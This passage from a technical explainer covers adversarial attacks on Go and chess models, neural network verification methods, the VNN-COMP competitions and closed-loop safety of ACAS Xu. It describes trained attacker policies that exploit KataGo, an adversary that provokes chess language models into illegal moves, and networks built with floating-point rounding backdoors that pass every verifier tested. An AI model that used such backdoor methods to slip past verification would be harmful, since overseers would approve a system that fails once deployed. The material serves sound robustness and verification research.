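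### Does the attacker always have the advantage?

Some of the results favour the defender. A small change to training can stop a fixed attack. KataGo's developers did it by changing fewer than one in a thousand self-play games. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers' training took 18 times as much computation as the defender's. If researchers could find new attacks with less computation, they could train a program against many more of them, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might protect it fully.

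Search also increases the computation needed to train an attacker, because the attacker has to practise against a slower opponent. After 500 processor-days of training, the atari attacker won more than 60 per cent of games against the nine-round network at 256 visits. It needed slightly more than four times the computation to get similar results at 1,024 visits. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

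But the defender has to prepare for every attack in advance, because the attacker needs only one that works and can search for it after the defence is finished. This is realistic for any program that people can download and run. Even a successful defence of this kind would only make attacks harder to find, and finding them could become easier as computers and training methods improve. A developer can reverse the order by updating the program as attacks appear, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as another line of research. Any guarantee would then apply to the updating process, because no single version would be safe.

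### What a trained attacker can measure

Like the trained poker attackers described earlier, these attackers establish only a lower bound on exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let each side play Black in half the games. A perfect player then scores at least 1/2 on average against anybody, and nobody can guarantee more. If an attacker wins a share *w* of its games, the program scores 1 − *w* against it, so

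> exploitability ≥ 1/2 − (1 − *w*) = *w* − 1/2.

The maximum is 1/2. For the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, the cyclic attack gives a lower bound of 0.47, close to the maximum. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the bound is 0.06. The nine-round network lost 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits, so the formula gives a negative number, which establishes nothing. Those losses still count as failures under the first of the three tests, because they resulted from blunders that an amateur would have avoided.

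The true exploitability could be 1/2 in every case, because a better attacker may always exist. In two cases in the nine-round experiment, poor attackers made networks look safer than they were. The atari attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits before its training stalled. A tester might then have called the network nearly safe, but the ninth-round attacker won 59 per cent at the same setting. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight also did badly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the ninth-round attacker beat all of those networks. The earlier attackers had probably settled on weak strategies and stopped improving.

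Nobody can calculate an exact best response in Go, as was done to put an upper limit on Cepheus's expected losses, and existing tools for verifying neural networks cannot establish such a limit for a program like KataGo either.

### The networks of 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed since the last of these attacks. A May 2026 release (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*) added experimental support for training transformers, although the playing engine could not run them yet. Transformer networks for play followed that summer. The game-analysis service AI Sensei said in a notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that these networks misread complicated fights less often.

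Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on any of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, with or without transformers, so their resistance to such attacks is unknown. The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for well over a year before an attack defeated it, and the vision transformer lost to one despite its design, so it would be unwise to assume that the new networks are safe. But the new networks are much stronger than that vision transformer and have trained on many more cyclic positions, so its results may not apply to them.

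Two news stories from 2026 don't settle the matter. In August the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This sounds like the cyclic attack, but the report doesn't include the network or the number of visits. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well, so the match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, not its worst case.

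### A card game and a chess model

Go programs may not be unusually fragile, since similar gaps between ordinary and worst-case results appear in other games. In *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI competitions, each player's hand is hidden, and there are about 2^101 possibilities for what the opponent may hold and draw. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays directly from a neural network without searching. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) built an agent that samples possible opponent hands and decks, tries plans for its turn against each sample, and picks the plan with the best average result.

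In one configuration the new searching agent won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL, so their head-to-head results suggest that they are equally good. Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each. After training, the attacker won 90.1 per cent of its games against ByteRL but only 61.9 per cent against the searching agent.

The comparison is imperfect because it uses different versions of the new agent. The version that drew level with ByteRL sampled 64 possibilities per decision and did not know the opponent's deck, while the version that lost 61.9 per cent of its games to the attacker sampled 16 and did know it. When the agent sampled 64 possibilities and knew the deck, the attacker won 69.3 per cent of games, so more sampling did not make it safer. Rubin also used an attack that other researchers had developed against ByteRL, and one designed for an opponent that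 searches might win more often. Still, the results show that ByteRL is highly exploitable, which was not apparent from its championship or its even match with the new agent.

Chess allows a test of a much simpler specification, that a model never makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small language models on chess games written as lists of moves. Six had standard training, in which a model learns only to predict the next move. For the other 18, the researchers added information about which moves were legal, where the pieces stood, or both. In each test game, an attacker played White and always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attacker succeeded if the model's preferred reply was illegal at any point in the game.

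All 24 models made illegal moves. Against the models that learned from random legal games, this attack worked in 97 to 100 per cent of games. The researchers also let White play without trying to cause an error, choosing moves at random or following the model's own predictions. The table shows how often models with standard training made an illegal move, by how White played and how many games the model had learned from.

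| White's moves | 500,000 training games | 10 million training games |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourite legal move | 41.9% | 17.2% |
| Random legal moves | 95.4% | 67.3% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 99.6% | 97.2% |

With twenty times as much data, the model failed less than half as often when White followed the model's own predictions, but its failure rate against the attacker fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

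## How is a neural network verified?

Attacks like those on KataGo and the chess models can only find failures. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no harmful input exists. Verifiers can now answer this question for many small networks and a few large ones, but usually only for a single decision and a small region of inputs.

### Regions and allowed outputs

A verifier needs a network *f*, a region *D* of inputs and a set *P* of allowed outputs. It tries to prove that

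> for every input *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) is in *P*.

The adversary can choose only the input *x*. For a collision-avoidance network such as those built for ACAS Xu, the input region might be a range of distances, headings and speeds for the other aircraft, and the allowed outputs might be every advisory except one.

Most research concerns a different example, *local robustness*. Take a photograph that the network labels correctly, and let the adversary change every colour value in it by at most ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows a change of two steps each, which people would hardly notice. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the question as a minimisation:

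*m* is the minimum, over all *x* in *D* and all wrong classes *i*, of the score of the correct class minus the score of class *i*.

If *m* is positive, no permitted change alters the label. If it is negative, the input that produces the minimum is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it.

The specification must therefore consist of inequalities between outputs. Nobody knows how to write "Do not make blunders that an amateur would avoid" as inequalities for every Go position.

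### Encoding a network exactly

Many networks, including Garrido Merchán's game players, consist of weighted sums and *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which replace negative inputs with 0. Weighted sums are easy to reason about, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

Suppose a ReLU has input *z* and output *y*, and *z* is known to lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Four inequalities and a switch *a*, which is either 0 or 1, describe the unit exactly:

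> *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u* × *a*, *y* ≤ *z* − *l* × (1 − *a*).

If *a* = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force *y* to equal *z*. If *a* = 0, the first and third force *y* to be 0. The verifier writes these conditions for every ReLU, adds the limits of the region, and passes the list to a general-purpose solver, which looks for the minimum *m*.

In principle, this method is sound, and it is also *complete*, meaning it settles every question given enough time. But *n* switches have 2^*n* possible settings, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has about 2 × 10^90. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

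If the verifier can show that *z* never changes sign within the region, that unit needs no switch. Tight bounds on the numbers inside the network therefore make the exact problem much smaller, and sometimes they are enough to prove the property without solving it.

### Bounding the outputs

*Interval bound propagation* calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then turns negative limits into 0. The method is fast and sound, but the limits can be very loose because it ignores how the numbers depend on one another.

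A tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 shows the problem:

> *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + 0.5.

The output *y* is always 0.5, so it meets a specification that *y* must be positive. Interval propagation treats the two units as independent, each with a range of 0 to 1. It therefore includes the case where the first is 0 and the second is 1, which cannot happen, and bounds *y* only between −0.5 and 1.5.

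Splitting the range of *x* into equal pieces and bounding *y* on each piece gives better limits:

| Pieces | Width of each | Limits on *y* in every piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

On a piece of width *w*, the lower limit is 0.5 − *w*. Cutting the input range into quarters raises the limit to 0.25, which proves that *y* is positive, while halves give a limit of 0, which does not. If a network has *d* inputs and each must be cut into quarters, the verifier has to check 4^*d* boxes. That is 1,024 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, the number of boxes has 1,850 digits.

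*Linear bound propagation* avoids this by expressing the limits in terms of *x*. Since *x* is never negative here, both units output *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* + 0.5 = 0.5. This proves the property without splitting.

The method has to approximate when a unit's input can have either sign. It then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

> *αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

where *α* can be any slope from 0 to 1. Let *x* in the tiny network now range from −1 to 1, which makes the upper line (*x* + 1)/2. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

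> *y* ≥ *αx* − (*x* + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (*α* − 0.5)*x*.

With *α* = 0 or *α* = 1, this bound drops to −0.5 at one end of the range, which is no better than intervals. With *α* = 0.5, it is 0 everywhere. The slope therefore matters, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But even the best slope gives a bound of 0 in this example, which is not enough because the specification requires *y* to be positive.

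### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* closes this gap. If *x* is positive, both units output *x*. If it is negative, both output 0. In either case *y* is 0.5, so two cases complete the proof. *Branch and bound* applies the same idea to whole networks:

1. Search for a counterexample with an ordinary attack, and stop if there is one.
2. Compute a lower bound on *m*. If it is positive, the property holds.
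3. Otherwise pick a ReLU whose sign is undecided, and split the problem into a case where its input is positive and a case where it is negative.
4. Bound both cases, discard any that are now proved, and go on splitting the rest.

Each split settles at least one ReLU and the network has finitely many, so the process must end. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input range instead can be quicker. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once, and most of the best verifiers now work this way.

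The 2026 competition allows a rough estimate of how much branching helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and computes linear bounds, then stops without splitting the problem. It proved 54 of the competition's 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while five of the tools that split the problem proved all 139. α,β-CROWN took a few seconds or less on most of these properties, whereas the original verification of the same networks took anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

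### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verifiers struggle with networks trained in the usual way, because the bounds become looser with every layer. Developers can instead train a network with verification in mind. The *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives wrong answers. The worst loss that an adversary could cause within the region lies between two numbers that a computer can calculate:

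> loss under an attack ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss computed from interval bounds.

*Adversarial training* reduces the number on the left. The resulting networks resist the attacks used in training, but they are hard to verify, and stronger attacks may still succeed. *Certified training* reduces the number on the right, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

Surprisingly, loose interval bounds work better in training than tighter linear ones. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss jump abruptly as the weights change, so training has more trouble reducing it. The best recent methods combine both ends:

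> training loss = (1 − *λ*) × loss under attack + *λ* × loss from interval bounds,

with *λ* between 0 and 1. The combined loss can be lower than the worst possible loss, so a low value proves nothing. That does no harm, because a sound verifier checks the finished network afterwards. In the method that Melis and colleagues propose, the network also learns from a *teacher*, a second network that has already had adversarial training. On attacked images, it learns to give the scores that the teacher gives on clean ones.

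Researchers measure the result by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained with one of the combined methods. Each network was tested on 10,000 images from either CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds per image.

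| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

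Protecting a network against changes of up to 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its accuracy on unaltered images from about 84 to 57 per cent. At the larger limit, only 35 per cent of images have a proof.

The undecided cases make it hard to compare networks. The true share of robust images lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent in the first row and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent in the second, so either network could be more robust. Across all six networks, the verifier used nearly 35 days of computing time on the 2,994 cases it could not decide. The equipment is also expensive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calculated most of its certified accuracies on a cluster with four high-end H100 graphics processors in every machine.

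Certified accuracy is calculated by considering the worst permitted change to each image, then averaging the results over a set of test images. A score of 66 per cent therefore doesn't establish whether the network is robust on the next photograph, and someone has to run the verifier again for that image. The proof also doesn't cover an adversary who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object, because those changes lie outside the region of permitted changes.

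### Networks with a built-in limit

Some designers avoid the search by limiting how fast a network's output can change. A network is *1-Lipschitz* if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than that distance. Distance here means straight-line distance, with each colour value as a coordinate.

The proof then takes a single run of the network. If the input moves by a distance *δ*, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2 × *δ*. A label whose score leads the next highest by *g* therefore stays the same under any input change shorter than *g*/√2. For example, a lead of 1.4 protects the label up to a distance of about 0.99.

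This approach works for much larger networks than branch and bound does. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They report certified accuracy at a distance of 1 up to 8 per cent higher than earlier Lipschitz networks. Their figures cannot be compared with those in the table above, because the regions have different shapes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, while an adversary limited to a distance of 1 can change a few values by much more than 8/255.

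More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, cites a finding that doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy. According to the review, the best network that relies on adversarial training alone was trained on 300 million generated images and keeps 74 per cent accuracy under attack, though without any proof. Researchers extrapolating from such results estimated that reaching the apparent ceiling of about 90 per cent would take around a billion times as much computation.

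### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* can provide a guarantee for a network of any size or design, but the guarantee is statistical. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. *RRISE* (2026) sets out the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If *p* is more than 1/2, no change to the image shorter than

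> *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ(*k*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *k* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The theorem holds because moving the image by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winning label's share of the vote drops from *p* to

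> Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *δ*/*σ*),

which reaches one half exactly when *δ* = *R*. The argument uses no facts about the network, so it doesn't matter how complicated the network is. But the guarantee belongs to the vote, and the network on its own may remain easy to fool.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label and the testers accept a 0.1 per cent risk of error. The lower limit is the value for which *p*^100,000 = 0.001, or about 0.99993, which gives a safe distance of 3.8*σ*. Since all the copies already agree, a larger distance would require more samples or more noise. At the same level of risk, testers who certify 50,000 images should expect up to 50 wrong certificates. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each took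 more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors.

Unlike the 3/*n* bound for aviation software, this statistical guarantee holds against an adversary who chooses the input. The samples come from noise that the defender adds, and altering the image does not change the distribution of that noise. If the estimate of *p* is right, the guarantee covers every change shorter than *R*.

The network first has to learn from noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, without this training, older methods certify about 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve. With it, the best older method certifies 69.8 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at a distance of 3, where distance is the sum of all the changes to an image.

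The paper reports 86.1 and 81.0 per cent at the same distances for its own method, which takes about a tenth of the time. The method avoids most of the sampling by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. These certificates are weaker than they look unless someone also bounds the approximation's error, because an adversary could look for inputs where the approximation is poor. *RRISE* saves time in a similar way, using a second network to predict the vote. It then calibrates the predictions on a set of images, which normally means assuming that later images will resemble the ones in that set.

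The highest certified accuracy on ImageNet still comes from methods that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents an alternative that is 9 to 12 times faster, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost.

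*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 25 benchmarks, or sets of instances, 16 of them in the main track. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95 per cent.

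In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the number of benchmarks rose to 30, with 24 in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. The share fell slightly, but seven benchmarks, including several hard ones, had moved up from the secondary track, so the fall doesn't show that verifiers got worse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the winner solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026.

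Some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026 show where the difficulties lie:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
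| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A solved instance often shows that the network fails, since 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 solutions were counterexamples. In the sentence benchmark, which includes questions put to medical chatbots, 61 per cent of the regions contained an input that the network misclassified. No tool proved any traffic-sign network robust around any of the test images.

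The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network had no unsolved instances, but for some of its properties the adversary could change only one pixel. The vision transformers were the hardest to verify, even though they are tiny by current standards and their designers had simplified them for the competition. Transformers contain several kinds of curved functions, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

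The verifier Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track and received no penalties, while α,β-CROWN received one.

Another result from 2026 is harder to believe. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties were true, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's claims may all be correct, but it produced nothing that would let anyone check them. It got full marks because the rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another entrant produces a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had deliberately left out images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

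### Real numbers and computer numbers

The usual proofs describe a network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in the common 64-bit format:

> (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

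The first result is wrong because 2^53 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. The order of additions differs between machines, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden backdoors. In exact arithmetic, a sum like the one above always equals 1 and the network behaves well, so a verifier that is correct for real numbers approves it. On a machine that adds in the other order, the sum equals 0, which makes the network give wrong answers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Verifying with more digits doesn't help, because it describes the ideal network more accurately but not the one that runs.

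This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it mainly threatens people who verify networks supplied by others. But rounding also affected the 2025 competition, where nobody had planted a backdoor. The organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they calculated two sets of results, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. One set accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organisers' machine, while the other allowed it to miss by up to a millionth.

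Only fifth and sixth place swapped in the ranking, but the number of penalties in the main track rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from one tool that estimates outputs by sampling. Under the exact rule, the tool NNV had received credit for 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors. Rounding may not have caused those errors, since NNV uses a probabilistic method for some large networks.

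A tolerance creates a problem, because a true property can become false when the limits are relaxed by a millionth. In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample to lie exactly within the region, and computed the network's output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to one ten-thousandth still earns points, but it doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. These rules make the scores reproducible, but they don't show what the network will do on other hardware.

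A proof covers a particular machine only if it accounts for that machine's arithmetic. If the order of the additions is fixed and known, interval propagation can do this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Without a fixed order this is much harder, since there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs. Szász and colleagues point to *fixed-point* arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so sums that stay within the available range are the same in any order, and the rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses machine arithmetic, for networks with a built-in limit on how much a change in the input can change the output.

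Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, and the solvers behind exact encodings use shortcuts that may make them unsound. In the long term, the competition's organisers want to require every claim that a property holds to come with a proof others can check. That would settle whether ACT was right about the vision transformers. The proof checker would still need an accurate description of the arithmetic on the machine that runs the network.

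## Why is a whole policy harder to verify than one decision?

The verifiers described so far settle questions about a single run of a network. A policy that steers an aircraft or plays a game runs its network over and over, and each action changes the next input. The policy and the environment it acts on form a *closed loop*. If *s* is the current state, *π*(*s*) the action that the policy picks, and *w* whatever the environment or an adversary contributes, the next state is

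> *s*′ = *F*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *w*).

Verifying the whole policy means showing that no sequence of permitted values of *w* can take the loop from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

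The specification also has to describe behavior over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual language for this, temporal logic. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so "the aircraft always stay 500 feet apart" and "the robot eventually reaches the door" each become a short formula.

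### How errors build up

The most direct method is *reachability analysis*. A tool computes a set containing every state the loop can be in after one step, uses that set as the input region for the next step, and so on. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool replaces each one with a simpler, slightly larger set. The next step starts from that larger set, and the tool enlarges the result again when it simplifies it.

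A car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and every second its controller steers it back by half that distance, so *u* = −0.5*x* and the next offset is *x* + *u*. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, *u* is between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that treats *x* and *u* as independent calculates that the next offset is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps calculated this way, the bounds are 58 metres either side of the centre, while the real car is within a millimetre of it.

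A tool that tracks the relation between *x* and *u* gets this example exactly right. For a neural network, it can usually track only an approximate relation, so some excess remains at every step. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but gives the tool more sets to track.

### A table compressed into networks

The best-studied closed-loop system with a neural network is ACAS Xu, which issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its seven inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.

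*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains where the networks came from. Engineers modelled encounters as a decision problem with chance events and used dynamic programming, a relative of backward induction, to score every advisory in every state on a grid. The resulting table filled hundreds of gigabytes. After the engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still had 120 million grid points and needed more than 2 GB. Existing avionics computers could hold about 120 MB, and getting new ones certified is slow and expensive.

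Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, which needed only 2.4 MB, to reproduce the scores. The network chose a different advisory from the table at 2 per cent of the grid points, but it had fewer near mid-air collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55 for the table. This is probably because the network interpolates smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest one. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

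Julian and colleagues noted that no number of simulations can guarantee correct behaviour in every state. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of the small networks and showed, for example, that 42 of them never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they got an answer, but the property itself turned out to be wrong, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory and this behaviour was acceptable. A third property, about a weak left turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically, failed on the one network it applied to.

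The best verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu question in the annual competition, but researchers still use the networks to test new ideas. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, uses them to test a method that bounds the probability of a wrong output. All these results concern single advisories, and none shows that the aircraft stay apart.

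### Real collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop. They made every assumption in the system's favour: the sensors are perfect, the drone obeys each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A collision meant that the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran worked backward from these states:

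1. Divide the collision states into boxes 500 feet wide, covering 100 feet per second of speed for each aircraft and 1.5 degrees of heading. Together with the possible previous advisories and vertical motions, this gives 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box and each possible turn, calculate which states one second earlier would lead into it. The equations of motion are simple enough to do this exactly.
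3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep only the states in which it really commands that turn.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves that the loop cannot reach the box, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where encounters begin.

Rounding reduces infinitely many possible inputs to a finite number of network runs, so the method works for networks of any size or design. But a successful proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs in flight.

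The search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder reached a slow drone before the drone could turn far enough. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back toward that path. Properties like those of Katz and colleagues do not rule out this second failure, because the networks did command a turn, but in the wrong direction.

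Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a collision just below that range, at 964 feet per second. They also ran 150 million random simulations of the same type of encounter, in which vertical separation shrinks over time. The drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in the few collisions that turned up, so a tester who relied on simulation would have concluded that only slow drones were at risk.

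The result applies to early prototype networks, and Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table in the same way, so the compression may not be the cause. The intruder was also hardly an adversary, since it could choose only its starting position and speed. Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision can clearly succeed. In the terms used earlier, the value of that game is a loss, so no policy can meet the specification "never collide" unless the specification also limits what the intruder may do.

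### Checking one decision everywhere

For some systems, physics provides a way to avoid following long runs. Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at speed *v*, with a gap *d* between them, and its brakes can slow it by *b* every second. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop closing, so it can still avoid a crash as long as

> *d* > *v*²/(2*b*).

With *v* = 20 metres per second and *b* = 5, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller lets it coast for one second from a gap of 65 metres, 45 metres remain and the car is still safe. From a gap of 55 metres, only 35 remain and a crash is unavoidable. The inequality is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. If the controller's action keeps the inequality true from every state where it holds, the car is safe on a trip of any length.

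Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use such invariants to turn a question about unlimited time into one about single decisions. For an invariant set *I*, the verifier has to show that

> for every *s* in *I* and every permitted *w*, *F*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *w*) is in *I*.

This question is harder than local robustness because *I* covers every situation the controller may face. The squared term in the example above adds to the difficulty, because most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that encloses the curves between straight pieces and then checks any doubtful cases exactly.

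The tool checked networks for a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu that issues climb and descend advisories to pilots. Earlier researchers had worked out an invariant for this problem. The system uses a separate network, with 270 ReLUs, for each previous advisory. For an intruder in level flight, the tool proved two of the eight networks safe for unlimited time, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six failed. In one failure, the network first advises a climb and then reverses to a steep descent, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide.

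The two successful proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and if the intruder is allowed to climb or descend, these two networks have counterexamples as well.

### Certificate functions

If nobody knows an invariant, researchers can search for one expressed as a function that assigns a number to every state. In discrete time, there are three main types of these functions.

| Function | Conditions | What it proves |
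|---|---|---|
| Barrier, *B* | *B* ≤ 0 in every starting state and *B* > 0 in every unsafe one. If *B*(*s*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*s*′) ≤ 0 for every permitted *w*. | The loop never reaches an unsafe state. |
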